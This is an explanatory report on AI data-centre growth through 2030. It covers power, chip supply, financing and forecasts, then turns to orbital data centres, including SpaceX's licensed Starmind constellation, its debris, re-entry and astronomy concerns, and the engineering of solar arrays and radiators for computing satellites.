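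In *Datacenters 2027*, Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis suggest that memory and processors could replace buildings and power as the main constraint in 2027 and 2028. Sales figures make this plausible. Chip makers sold about 26 million H100e in the year to September 2026. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate that You found, they will sell about 65 million the following year. Those chips would need 55 GW if they were as efficient as the ones at Colossus 2, but only 26 GW if they all had the efficiency Epoch AI expects in 2028. If developers add 50 GW in 2027, some of that capacity could be left without chips.

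It is harder to judge whether companies can finance this growth. Epoch AI's estimate for Hyperion works out at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including chips, and at that price 50 GW would cost $1.9 trillion. In June Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth depends increasingly on outside finance. In August it argued, citing Anthropic's expansion, that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Ontiveros and colleagues report just under $1 trillion in binding data-centre leases signed between January and mid-October 2026, but expect interest rates to rise as companies borrow to build.

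Investment figures for single sites need care because many leave out the chips. *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+* (Deutscher, 2026) reports a budget for the whole campus, which Meta plans to build to 5 GW, that is smaller than Epoch AI's estimate of $78 billion for 2 GW.

Local opposition has grown quickly. According to AIAIAI.FYI, 71% of American adults told Gallup in March 2026 that they opposed AI data centres in their area. The share who told Pew that data centres are mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% in January to 54% in the summer. In July, New York's governor issued an executive order on very large data centres. AIAIAI.FYI's *Energy & data centers* reports that the state has not decided whether the order covers a 500 MW project that the Tonawanda Seneca and the Sierra Club are fighting in court.

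Opposition has not yet cut the number of proposals. Companies proposed 84 data centres of more than 100 MW worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's hand-checked list includes only eight contested, blocked or cancelled projects, though it is probably incomplete. A cancelled plan can also reappear under another company's name. For example, OpenAI dropped an expansion at Abilene, and Microsoft took a 900 MW site next door.

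### Does power stop growth or only make it dearer?

People who expect power shortages to stop growth point out that a data centre takes one or two years to build, while a large power plant or transmission line takes four or more. If turbine factories are full, no company can speed this up in the short run by spending more. Hyperion's finished buildings are the clearest evidence for this view.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing, so companies will pay far more for it before they leave chips idle. A facility with 1 GW of IT power, a peak PUE of 1.3 and 70% average use would draw about 8 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, which costs about $640 million at $80 per megawatt-hour. The site itself costs about $38 billion, or $7.6 billion a year over five years. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the total annual cost by only about 8%. Companies can use the extra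 money to buy smaller engines, take over another buyer's place in the queue for turbines or move to a region with spare power.

Worldwide, the evidence from 2026 favours the reply, because developers found power for about 22 GW of new AI chips. The case for it is weaker for the largest single sites. A company can spread 2 GW over ten places that each have some spare capacity, but one site of that size needs its own power plant. Power shortages are therefore more likely to slow growth in the size of the largest site than growth in the world's total capacity.

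### Published projections for 2027 to 2030

Most public forecasts cover all data centres, not just those for AI, and they use different units. Joule Post's *How Much Energy Does an AI Data Center Use?* (2026) reports IEA figures of 485 TWh in 2025 and about 950 TWh in 2030, which is growth of 14% a year. The research firm Gartner expects 565 TWh in 2026, up 26% from 2025. If that rate continued, the total would be about 1,440 TWh in 2030.

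Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projects that US data centres will use 649 TWh in 2030, up from 192 TWh in 2024. If this projection and the IEA's global one were both right, data centres in the rest of the world would use about 300 TWh in 2030, roughly what they used in 2025, so at least one of the projections is probably wrong.

Forecasts also change quickly. In April 2025 the research firm BloombergNEF expected American data-centre demand to be about 78 GW in 2035. It had raised that estimate to 106 GW by December 2025, and to 194 GW in July 2026 (James, 2026, *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*).

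Forecasts of capacity vary as much as forecasts of electricity demand. The property company JLL expects the world's data-centre capacity to grow from 103 GW to 200 GW by 2030, according to EconoTimes' *AI Data-Center Capacity Set to Nearly Double as Grid Limits Tighten*. Ontiveros and colleagues expect developers to add about 50 GW in 2027 alone, about half the growth JLL expects by 2030. The investor Brad Gerstner guessed about 25 GW for 2027. Ontiveros and colleagues respond that 40 campuses due that year already have more than 24 GW in an advanced stage of construction. That makes 25 GW look low, unless many of those sites open late or without chips. The IEA counts 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of about 50 GW, according to Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, but these will open over several years.

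These two figures for 2027 give a rough range for the world's AI computing power in 2030. Suppose that all the new capacity is IT power for AI and that it supports 2,500 H100e per megawatt:

25 GW a year for four years = 100 GW, or 250 million H100e

50 GW a year for four years = 200 GW, or 500 million H100e

With the 40 million H100e already running, the total at the end of 2030 would be about 290 to 540 million, so capacity would double every 13 to 17 months. The low case adds about as much capacity as JLL expects. Both cases assume that annual construction stops growing after 2027. Better chips in 2029 and 2030 would raise both totals.

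Extending the current nine-month doubling time instead gives about 1.7 billion H100e. At 2,500 H100e per megawatt, those chips would need nearly 700 GW, about one and a half times average US electricity use in 2024.

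## What has been flown, licensed and announced in orbit

Companies that can't get turbines or grid connections fast enough on the ground have begun applying to put data centres in orbit. By July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio links of American satellites, had received applications that year for more than 1.2 million satellites, according to *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations* (Lewis, 2026). Most would be orbital data centres, which are satellites that carry accelerators and run AI workloads on solar power. The table sorts the main projects by the furthest stage each has reached.

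| Project | Furthest stage | Satellites planned |
|---|---|---|
| Three-Body (China) | 12 satellites launched in May 2025 | 2,800 |
| Starcloud | one satellite launched in November 2025; application filed for the rest | 88,000 |
| Project Suncatcher (Google) | parts tested on the ground; prototypes due in 2027 | not given |
| Starmind (SpaceX) | licence granted on 25 November 2026 | 1,000,000 |
| Project Sunrise (Blue Origin) | application filed | 51,600 |
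| Stampede (Cowboy Space) | application filed | 20,000 |
| Orbital Chenguang (China) | $8.4 billion in credit lines announced in April 2026 | not given |
| Vera Rubin for space (Nvidia) | announced on 1 December 2026 | none (a computing platform) |

Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a satellite of about 50 kg carrying a single Nvidia H100. The company used the chip to run Gemma, a small open model from Google, and to train a tiny language model on the works of Shakespeare. This showed that an ordinary data-centre chip can work in orbit, at least for a while. It provides little evidence about large clusters, which also need a network to connect their chips.

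The Chinese company Adaspace launched the first 12 satellites of the Three-Body constellation. The constellation's developers say these satellites can together perform 5,000 trillion operations per second. If those are 8-bit operations, that is about the speed of 2.5 H100s. The satellites' main job is to process images and other data collected in orbit, so that less has to be sent to Earth.

Google has tested its chips for radiation damage and tested its laser links on the ground. In 2025 it said it would launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* (Jewett, 2026) reports that Nvidia and SpaceX redesigned the Vera Rubin platform, the generation after the GB300, for conditions in space.

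Blue Origin, Starcloud and Cowboy Space are still waiting for the FCC to decide on their applications. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that nine companies have such plans, five of them American, and that only SpaceX has approval. *Rings in the Sky* (Boley, Lawler and Rein, 2026) notes that operators commonly file for more orbits than they use, so the numbers in the applications are best read as upper limits.

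The stage a project has reached is a poor guide to how large it will become. SpaceX is much better placed than Starcloud to build a large constellation, although Starcloud has flown a GPU and SpaceX has yet to fly AI1, its first computing satellite. SpaceX already operates more than 10,000 satellites and owns the rockets that launch them.

### AI1, the first Starmind satellite

AI1 will fly in a dawn-dusk orbit, according to *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* (Boucher, 2026). Some reports give its power as 120 kW, which is the computing load, and others as 150 kW, which is the output of the solar array. The other 30 kW is presumably for pumps, laser links, thrusters and conversion losses, with some margin for panels that weaken with age.

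The 120 kW figure is the right one for comparisons with data centres on the ground, because it corresponds to IT power. The 150 kW figure is closer to facility power, and their ratio, 1.25, is within the usual range for peak PUE.

The satellites will be 70–75 metres across, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). SpaceX puts each satellite's mass at 3,000 kg, as Lewis reports, and the total area of its body, solar panels and radiators at about 800 m². That area is roughly consistent with a power of 150 kW. Sunlight in orbit delivers 1,361 watts per square metre, so panels that convert 25% of it would need about 440 m² to supply that power, leaving about 360 m² for the body and radiators.

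If the mass and power figures are for the same design, AI1 carries 40 kW of computing hardware per tonne. SpaceX may well change the design. It told the FCC that it would fly different versions of the hardware, and Boley and colleagues note a later filing that mentions areas of up to 1,500 m².

One AI1 could power slightly less than one GB200 cabinet, whose servers need 130 kW. At the efficiency of the chips in Colossus 2, it would have about 142 H100e. To match the IT power of Colossus 2, SpaceX would need:

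1,246,000 kW ÷ 120 kW = about 10,400 satellites

That is about as many satellites as SpaceX operates today. A million AI1s would have 120 GW of IT power, more than three times as much as all the AI chips now running on the ground.

### What the FCC granted and what it deferred

The FCC's order of 25 November (DA 26-1273) allows SpaceX to operate up to one million satellites in six altitude bands between 500 and 1,002 km. *Starmind* (Canales, 2026) reports that the FCC called the order the first American authorisation for a constellation of data centres in space. The agency denied petitions against it from Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society.

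The licence deals mostly with radio, rather than with how much computing SpaceX will offer customers or when. Starmind satellites will send nearly all their data by laser, to each other and to Starlink, SpaceX's broadband network. If a laser link fails, SpaceX may use two radio frequency bands to track the satellite, check its condition and send it commands. It must stop any transmission that causes documented harmful interference, and it can't claim protection from interference by others, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*.

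The FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding debris only for satellites below 600 km. Four of the six bands start at 686 km or higher (GeekRadar, *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit*, 2026), and SpaceX must file a final debris plan and have its licence modified before it uses them. The FCC normally requires dead satellites in this region to re-enter the atmosphere within five years. SpaceX asked to move some of the higher satellites into disposal orbits around the Earth or the Sun instead, and the FCC deferred that request.

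This condition affects most of the constellation. In March SpaceX described a layout with 998,240 satellites, all in the four higher bands. Boley and colleagues found that the bands in a later version add up to 1,198,120 satellites, more than the million SpaceX applied for. The difference of about 200,000 satellites appears to come from the two bands below 600 km. If so, SpaceX could fly those satellites without a further decision on debris. At 120 kW each, they would have 24 GW of IT power, about as much as the AI chips that started running on the ground in 2026.

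### Why a licence is not a schedule

SpaceX keeps the licence only if it has enough satellites working in their assigned orbits by each of four deadlines. The last column shows how many it would have to add each year, on average, between one deadline and the next.

| Deadline | Satellites operating | Added per year |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 | |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
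| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 | 133,000 |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 |

Operators worldwide added nearly 12,000 active satellites to low Earth orbit in the five years to July 2026, or about 2,400 a year. The last step in the table would require adding them a hundred times as fast, not counting replacements for worn-out satellites. The two lower bands have room for the 100,000 satellites due in 2035 but not for the 500,000 due in 2038, so SpaceX also needs approval for the higher bands by 2038.

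SpaceX asked the FCC in its application to waive both the deadlines and the surety bond, money that an operator forfeits if it fails to deploy, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The FCC set deadlines anyway, but asked for no bond because its new rules don't require one from systems of this kind. It declined to judge whether orbital data centres are commercially viable.

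Missing a deadline may do SpaceX little harm. In March 2026 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, wrote that Amazon's broadband constellation would miss a deadline by about 1,000 satellites. Canales reports that the FCC responded in June by weakening Amazon's rights to its frequencies for each month of delay. That penalty would hardly affect Starmind, which uses radio only as a backup and has no frequency protection to lose.

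SpaceX said in its May 2026 filing for a stock-market listing that it aims to add 100 GW of orbital computing a year, which "will require thousands of launches per year". By Canales's count, regulators have approved or cleared about 145 launches a year for Starship, the rocket the plan depends on. SpaceX also warned investors that orbital computing is technically complex and unproven, that the hardware faces a harsh environment, and that the business may never become commercially viable (Via Satellite 2026, citing Reuters).

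Such warnings are standard in stock-market filings, since companies list every risk they can think of to guard against lawsuits. The launch figure is more informative because it is SpaceX's own estimate of what its goal requires. Canales expects a pilot fleet at most. He used to work at Viasat, which opposed the licence, but his argument uses published numbers that anyone can check.

### Collisions and debris

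A collision in orbit produces thousands of fragments, each of which can hit something else. Lewis, a debris researcher at the University of Birmingham, calculated how many satellites a constellation can keep at a given altitude before its own collisions create fragments faster than they disappear. He generously assumed that the orbit starts empty of other satellites and debris, and that operators steer away from predicted collisions and dispose of old satellites properly.

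Starmind exceeds the limit for a runaway, in which the number of fragments grows without end. Lewis first assumed satellites of 575 kg and 37 m², like a recent Starlink. Starmind was still above the limit when he repeated the calculation with SpaceX's figures of 3,000 kg and 800 m².

Some of its rivals have the same problem. At 700 km, the limit is 16,824 satellites like Starlink's, and Cowboy Space wants 20,000. The limit would be 40,272 for smaller satellites like Amazon's, so whether Cowboy Space exceeds it depends on a design that could still change. At 1,800 km, the top of Blue Origin's range, the limit is less than one satellite. Starcloud would exceed the limit if its satellites had just twice the mass and area of the one it has flown.

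A weakness of Lewis's method is that it doesn't show whether the trouble would start in ten years or in three hundred, because "runaway" means growth without limit over infinite time.

SpaceX had replied to similar objections in March, before Lewis's study came out, in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026). It calculated that Starmind would occupy only 0.005% of the space between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 km. The arithmetic is correct, as SpaceX drew a tube one kilometre wide around each of its 1,544 orbits, and together the tubes fill about 55 million of 1.1 trillion cubic kilometres.

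But volume is a poor measure of collision risk. In one of SpaceX's bands, 11,131 satellites share a single orbit, 4 km apart, or about half a second of travel at orbital speed. Satellites in the same orbit move together and are rarely a danger to each other. The danger comes from a satellite that fails and sinks through the orbits below. In the layout that Boley and colleagues reconstructed, neighbouring dawn-dusk rings run in opposite directions, so a dead satellite could meet those in the next ring nearly head-on.

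SpaceX's better argument is its record of, by its own account, only one inactive satellite in orbit after more than 20,000 satellite-years of operation. It also says it will test new satellites at low altitude before raising them. If one in 10,000 Starmind satellites were dead at any time, a million of them would include about 100 dead ones. Each would have about 20 times the area of the Starlink satellite Lewis used, and many would be at 950 km or more, where the much thinner air would take far longer to drag them down. SpaceX's success at lower altitudes is therefore only partial evidence for the higher bands, which may be why the FCC held back its approval there.

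### Metals from re-entering satellites

Satellites that re-enter the atmosphere mostly burn up, and their metal turns into fine particles. Aluminium oxide in particular may speed up reactions that destroy ozone. Nobody has measured the effect of re-entries on the scale of Starmind, but the mass involved is easy to estimate. If each satellite weighs 3 tonnes and lasts five years:

1,000,000 satellites × 3 tonnes ÷ 5 years = 600,000 tonnes a year

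Meteoroids bring in perhaps 10,000 to 40,000 tonnes a year, so the satellites would add at least 15 times as much. The satellites' mass is an upper limit on the metal released, because part of each satellite is not metal and some pieces could reach the ground.

SpaceX acknowledged "current gaps in scientific understanding" of how satellites burn up. It promised to start with far fewer satellites than the licence allows, to time some re-entries so that scientists can observe them, and to adjust its plans if the measurements are worrying. A gradual start would help only if someone had the power to stop the expansion, and SpaceX didn't say what result would make it stop.

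Debris rules make this problem harder, because bringing every dead satellite down within five years clears the orbits but puts metal into the atmosphere. Moving them to higher orbits or sending them towards the Sun would keep the metal out of the atmosphere, but it takes fuel and may leave debris in space for much longer.

### Astronomy

Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, where a higher number means a fainter object and a difference of five magnitudes is a factor of 100 in brightness. The faintest stars most people can see under a dark sky are at about magnitude 6. The International Astronomical Union recommends that satellites stay below 600 km and fainter than magnitude 7, with a stricter brightness limit above 550 km. SpaceX has adopted magnitude 7 as a goal for Starmind, but four of Starmind's six altitude bands are above 600 km.

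Magnitude 7 is an ambitious goal for a satellite of this size. Boley and colleagues treat each satellite as a matt sphere with an area of 800 m² that reflects 20% of the light, a method that matched early Starlink satellites well on average. For a satellite directly overhead at 1,000 km and lit from the side, their formula gives a magnitude of about 0.8, as bright as some of the brightest stars. SpaceX would have to make it about 300 times fainter to reach the goal. Shading the satellite and tilting its panels can achieve part of this reduction, because the real panels face the Sun rather than the ground. But Boley and colleagues note that current satellites are still brighter than the recommended limit.

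Researchers found that dawn-dusk satellites would form rings that pass through the sky twice a day, most noticeably in winter. Without dimmer satellites or a limit on their number, people would at times see more satellites than stars.

More satellites would also interfere with telescopes. *The Impact of Artificial Space Objects on Optical Astronomy* (2026) puts the chance that an object brighter than magnitude 7 crosses a five-second exposure of a field five degrees wide at 4% today and nearly 100% with a hundred times as many satellites. The calculation assumes that future satellites have today's mix of brightness and altitude. Starmind differs in both, since its satellites are larger but about half of them would be in dawn-dusk orbits, where observers at middle latitudes would see them mainly around twilight.

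*Large or bright satellite constellations* (2026) simulates a million SpaceX satellites at magnitudes 5 to 7 and finds that their scattered light adds only 0.1–0.2% to the natural brightness of a dark sky. This suggests that satellite trails across images are a bigger problem than the overall brightening of the sky.

Marcy (2026), in *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth*, calculates that orbital data centres would shine at magnitude −5 to −7, far brighter than any star in the night sky. He assumes solar arrays four kilometres wide that supply 5 GW each and have nearly 20,000 times the area of an AI1, so his figures do not apply to the AI1 design.

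Infrared telescopes face a separate problem, because a computing satellite must give off its heat as infrared light. SpaceX says no widely accepted standards exist for this and that it is developing models with the US National Science Foundation.

### Whose job is it to weigh these effects?

The FCC ruled that any effects on the environment or astronomy are outside its jurisdiction, Smith reports. SpaceX had argued for this, saying that the National Environmental Policy Act excludes decisions whose effects are entirely outside the United States, and that other federal agencies, such as the Federal Aviation Administration, already review launches.

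The dispute is about where a satellite's effects occur. The satellite operates in space, but Americans would see it from the ground, and particles from its re-entry would drift through the atmosphere above them. The review of launches doesn't set a limit on a satellite's brightness in orbit. The American Astronomical Society, which said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the decision, argues that the FCC should consider astronomy because no other licensing agency can.

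SpaceX argues that the FCC has no power to regulate satellite brightness. If that is right, its magnitude 7 goal is voluntary. The FCC requires SpaceX to report twice a year how many satellites are in orbit, how many have re-entered and how often operators had to act to avoid a close approach, so outsiders will be able to follow the debris risk as the fleet grows.

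## How to size the power and cooling of a computing satellite

Most of a computing satellite's surface is solar panel or radiator. The panels supply electricity to the chips, which turn it into heat, and the radiators get rid of that heat. A few published numbers are enough to calculate both areas and, from them, the mass, which determines how much computing a rocket can carry. The example here is a satellite with 120 kW of computing hardware, the average load SpaceX plans for AI1, in a dawn-dusk orbit at 600 km.

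The satellite's other equipment adds to this load. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) allows about 25% for it, judging by its battery sizes. Adding 25% brings the example to 150 kW, nearly all of which becomes heat.

### The solar array

The required area is the power needed divided by the power that a square metre of array can still deliver at the end of the satellite's life. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a feasibility study from a research organisation, assumes cheap silicon cells like those on Starlink satellites and a life of five years. Its assumptions give these steps:

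| Step | Multiply by | Watts per m² |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight above the atmosphere | | 1,361 |
| Cell efficiency | 0.20 | 272 |
| Gaps between cells, wiring, heat and conversion | 0.721 | 196 |
| Share of time in sunlight | 0.95 | 186 |
| Share of power left after five years | 0.659 | 123 |

150,000 W ÷ 123 W per m² = about 1,220 m²

Ageing is the biggest loss after cell efficiency. Radiation damages the cells, and Forethought assumes that they lose 8% of their power each year. The array has to produce about 240 kW when new to deliver 150 kW at the end of its life.

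SpaceX's figures for AI1 have moved towards this result. In June 2026 it rated the panels at 150 kW and 250 W per square metre, according to Quartz (2026), which implies an area of about 600 m². If those panels aged as Forethought assumes, they would produce 99 kW after five years, less than the average computing load. SpaceX's own page on Starmind also gives 150 kW as the peak draw of the computing hardware, so even a new array would have had no spare power at peak load. By October SpaceX had raised the panels' rating to more than 250 kW per satellite, according to Jin (2026), in *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт*.

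Better solar cells would shrink the array. The triple-junction cells on many spacecraft convert about 30% of sunlight to electricity, and those on one Chinese satellite lost about 0.18% of their power a year. With triple-junction cells, the example satellite would need an array of about 530 m². But Forethought estimates that they cost $50–100 per watt, compared with $0.20–0.50 for commercial silicon cells, so using them would add at least $8 million to the cost of each satellite.

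Another option is to let the computing load fall as the array ages. Forethought expects about 9% of the chips to fail each year, slightly faster than the panels fade. An array sized for the first day would therefore remain just big enough for the surviving chips. This would save about a third of the array's area, but the satellite would have 120 kW of working hardware only at the start. Forethought mentions this option but leaves it out of its model.

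### How much more a panel yields in orbit

Manufacturers rate ground-based solar panels in sunlight of 1,000 W per square metre. At a good site, night, weather and the angle of the Sun reduce average output to 28–32% of the rated output, according to Forethought. A panel of 20% efficiency therefore averages 56–64 W per square metre on the ground. In a dawn-dusk orbit it averages about 259 W, 4.0 to 4.6 times as much. If the orbital panel's output fades by 8% a year, it averages 3.3 to 3.8 times the ground panel's output over five years. Forethought's own estimate is three to five times.

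*Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from NSDPI, a national-security institute at the University of Virginia, repeats a higher figure, that a solar panel in orbit produces eight times as much energy as one on the ground. That would be right for a cloudy site where panels average about 16% of their rating, but a developer who wanted cheap solar power would choose a sunnier one. At noon on a clear day the atmosphere blocks only about a quarter of the sunlight, far less than the loss of about 95% that the paper also repeats.

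### When the satellite still needs batteries

Even in a dawn-dusk orbit, a satellite passes through the Earth's shadow for part of the year. The standard eclipse formula, which appears in Turyshev (2026), *Orbital Data Centers*, depends on the altitude and on the angle between the Sun and the orbital plane. At 600 km it gives eclipses for about three months a year. At the solstice the satellite spends about 21 minutes of every 97-minute orbit in shadow, or about five hours a day. *To Boldly Go*, a SemiAnalysis study of orbital computing by Nishball, Myana and Holbrook (2026), gives a much lower figure of at most 35 minutes a day. Over the whole year the satellite is in shadow about 4% of the time, close to the 5% in Forethought's sizing.

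Running the whole satellite through a 21-minute eclipse takes 52 kWh. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling* assumes batteries that can still deliver 75–150 watt-hours per kilogram at the end of their life, so the batteries would weigh 345–690 kg. In sunlight, the array would need to produce about 195 kW to recharge them while powering the chips. It could do that when new, but not from the third year on.

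The example uses the simpler option of stopping the chips during eclipses. The satellite would lose about 4% of its computing time in a year, and a battery of around 100 kg would power the other equipment, which draws 30 kW.

An orbit in permanent sunlight would also solve the problem, but it has to be much higher, at about 1,600 km, according to a University of Pennsylvania study of tethered satellites. Satellites in ordinary low orbits have sunlight only about 60% of the time, according to Nishball and colleagues, so the array would have to grow to more than 1,900 m². The batteries needed for the 35-minute eclipse in such an orbit would weigh 580–1,170 kg.

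### Cooling by radiation alone

On the ground, air and water carry heat away from the chips. In a vacuum, heat can leave only as infrared light, and the amount depends on the temperature and finish of the surface:

Heat radiated per m² = emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × temperature⁴

The temperature is in kelvin, which is degrees Celsius plus 273. Emissivity is 1 for a perfect emitter and 0.92 for the white paint that Forethought assumes. At 20 °C, one square metre of painted surface radiates 385 W. A flat panel radiates from both faces, so it gives off 770 W per square metre of panel.

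A radiator also absorbs heat. Forethought subtracted 137 W per square metre for direct sunlight, sunlight reflected from the Earth and infrared from the Earth, which left 633 W at 20 °C. A commenter pointed out that white paint reflects sunlight but absorbs infrared as readily as it emits it, so the radiator absorbs 92% of the Earth's infrared that reaches it, not the 9% Forethought used. The commenter also noted that Forethought had counted the heat radiated from both faces but the infrared absorbed from the Earth on only one. With both corrections, the radiator absorbs 248 W per square metre, leaving 522 W.

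The researchers accepted the correction to the absorption and agreed that 522 W was right for the worst case, which would add about 1% to the total cost. They then suggested turning the radiators edge-on to the Sun, which would raise the figure to about 650 W at an altitude of 675 km. The commenter replied that this could make things worse, because the solar panels would then heat the radiators, and panels are hotter than the Earth. They didn't settle the point. It matters most for cool radiators, since the edge-on layout would reject 25% more heat at 20 °C but only 8% more at 97 °C.

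The next table uses the corrected worst case of 248 W absorbed per square metre and a heat load of 150 kW. The mass is based on 3.6 kg per square metre, Forethought's conservative figure for panels and plumbing.

| Radiator temperature | Radiated per m² | Left after absorbed heat | Area needed | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 770 W | 522 W | 287 m² | 1,030 kg |
| 45 °C | 1,069 W | 821 W | 183 m² | 660 kg |
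| 60 °C | 1,285 W | 1,037 W | 145 m² | 520 kg |
| 97 °C | 1,958 W | 1,710 W | 88 m² | 320 kg |

Temperature has the largest effect in the formula because it is raised to the fourth power. Heating the panel from 20 °C to 97 °C raises its absolute temperature by 26% and makes it radiate 2.5 times as much heat. The heat it absorbs stays the same, so the net heat it gives off is 3.3 times as much. Better paint would help much less, because the panel's emissivity of 0.92 is already close to the maximum of 1.

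The 97 °C row comes from Musk's statement that GPUs are designed to run at 370 kelvin. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) uses that temperature to estimate that a satellite shedding 40 kW needs 38 m² of radiating surface, or a 19 m² panel radiating from both faces. The estimate ignores absorbed heat and treats the surface as a perfect emitter. The same method gives a 71 m² panel for 150 kW, which is about a fifth too small. At 20 °C the result would be nearly 40% too small, because absorbed heat is then a much larger share of the total.

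### What limits the temperature

A radiator is always cooler than the chips it serves, because heat flows only from hot to cold. Turyshev, who works at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, adds up the temperature drops through the chip's package, into a liquid-cooled metal plate, along the coolant loop and across the radiator panel. Even without these drops, a radiator at 77 °C would be close to the limit.

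Forethought reports that GPUs automatically slow down at around 83–85 °C and that the coolant runs 15–25 °C below the chip, which limits the coolant to perhaps 40–60 °C. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) gives a similar limit for Nvidia's newer Rubin chip. Rubin runs at 85–90 °C inside when the coolant is at 45 °C, and the paper estimates that it has to slow down if the coolant goes above 60 °C. The temperature in the 97 °C row is therefore too high for today's chips.

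A loop carrying 150 kW needs about 3.6 kg of water per second if the water warms by 10 °C as it passes the chips. Pumping faster helps a little, because the water warms less and the radiator can run hotter, but the pump's power grows faster than the flow. Forethought also considered heat pumps, which could run the radiators hotter than the chips, but judged that the benefits did not justify the difficulties.

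Hotter chips also waste more power, because more current leaks through their transistors. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that a Rubin chip needs 0.213 joules per token (a word or part of a word) with 45 °C coolant and 0.274 joules with 60 °C coolant, 29% more. If the example satellite used the same power at both temperatures, the hotter radiator would be 38 m² smaller and about 140 kg lighter. But doing the same work would take 29% more power, which would make the solar array about 750 kg heavier. The radiator would also have to shed 29% more heat, so it would need an area of 186 m², slightly more than at 45 °C.

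The size of the penalty is uncertain because Gaalema and colleagues extrapolated these energy figures from a single published operating point, and their own design depends on cool chips. The penalty would have to be several times smaller for the hotter radiator to save mass, so the example uses 45 °C.

Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft spans wider than a Boeing* reports that AI1 has up to 110 m² of liquid-cooled radiators. By the same arithmetic, if that is the area of the panels and both faces radiate, they have to run at 72–79 °C to shed the peak load of 150 kW, depending on whether they face the Sun. To shed the average load of 120 kW, they have to run at 55–63 °C. If the 110 m² already counts both faces, the panels would have to be hotter than 110 °C even at 120 kW, so that reading is very unlikely. AI1 could therefore just about cool its average load with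 ordinary chips, but at peak it would need chips that tolerate more heat, or could run only in short bursts.

### How heavy a radiator is

The International Space Station's radiators reject about 70 kW, or about 13 W per kilogram, according to Forethought. At that rate, the example satellite would need 11.5 tonnes of radiators. Nishball and colleagues use the station to argue that cooling is the largest structural constraint on orbital computing. Forethought expects 170–360 W per kilogram from carbon-fibre panels and concludes that cooling is unlikely to be a major bottleneck.

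The gap between 13 and 360 comes from differences in radiator temperature and weight. Ammonia leaves the station's radiators at about −40 °C. Running radiators at 20–40 °C instead raises the heat radiated per square metre 2.5 to 3.3 times. The rest of the improvement, a factor of five to eight, has to come from lighter construction. Forethought assumes 2.4–3.6 kg per square metre, including plumbing. The station's figures imply roughly 13–17 kg, depending on whether its radiators cover 422 m², as Tom's Hardware reports, or 325 m², as Nishball and colleagues report.

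So the optimistic case depends mainly on lightweight radiator panels. NASA has built carbon-composite radiators and tested them on the ground. Forethought estimates from the results that a whole system would reach about 90 W per kilogram, which is half its conservative figure. Correcting the heat balance also lowers Forethought's range to about 145–315 W per kilogram.

Protecting against punctures also adds mass. The expected number of holes from micrometeoroids and debris is proportional to the radiator's area and its time in orbit, and one hole can drain a coolant loop. Designers therefore split a large radiator into sections that they can close off, which takes extra valves, sensors and pipes. Turyshev allows 2–10 kg per square metre for complete radiators with this protection, or 370–1,830 kg for the example. AI1 will have shielding and spare pumping loops, according to Tom's Hardware.

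### From area to specific power

Specific power is the computing load divided by the mass of the whole satellite. Forethought describes a solar array like those on Starlink's V3 satellites, which produces 91 W per kilogram when new, and a lighter design that exists only on paper, which produces 189 W. Turyshev gives 7–40 kg per kilowatt for everything except power and cooling (the frame, thrusters, propellant, lasers, shielding, and chips with their housing) and uses 15 in a worked example. The light case below uses 7 kg per kilowatt.

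| Part | Base case | Light case |
|---|---|---|
| Solar array | 2,630 kg | 1,265 kg |
| Radiators at 45 °C | 660 kg | 440 kg |
| Battery | 100 kg | 100 kg |
| Everything else | 1,800 kg | 840 kg |
| Total | 5,190 kg | 2,645 kg |
| Specific power | 23 kW per tonne | 45 kW per tonne |

The solar array is about half the mass in both cases, and the radiators are 13–17%. Turyshev's total of 34–59 kg per kilowatt (17–29 kW per tonne) agrees with the base case, but his array is smaller (5.6 m² per kilowatt of computing, against 10.2) and his radiator is larger (2.5 m² against 1.5). Ageing explains part of the difference in array size, since his cells keep 75–95% of their power and Forethought's keep only 66%.

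SpaceX's filed mass for AI1 implies 40 kW per tonne, which is near the top of this range. SpaceX's page on Starmind lists 70 kW per tonne, which would mean a satellite of 1.7 tonnes based on the average load or 2.1 tonnes based on the peak. The 70 kW per tonne figure predates the larger panels. Even if the new 250 kW array were as light as Forethought's paper design, it would weigh about 1.3 tonnes and leave 0.4–0.8 tonnes for everything else.

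### Testing the claim of 100 kW per tonne

In October 2025 Musk said that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, with 100 kW of computing per tonne, would add 100 GW of AI computing each year. Van Berkel quotes this claim and compares it with Starlink satellites, which SpaceX builds in the thousands.

| Satellite | Mass | Array power when new | kW per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink V1 (van Berkel) | 300 kg | 10 kW | 33 |
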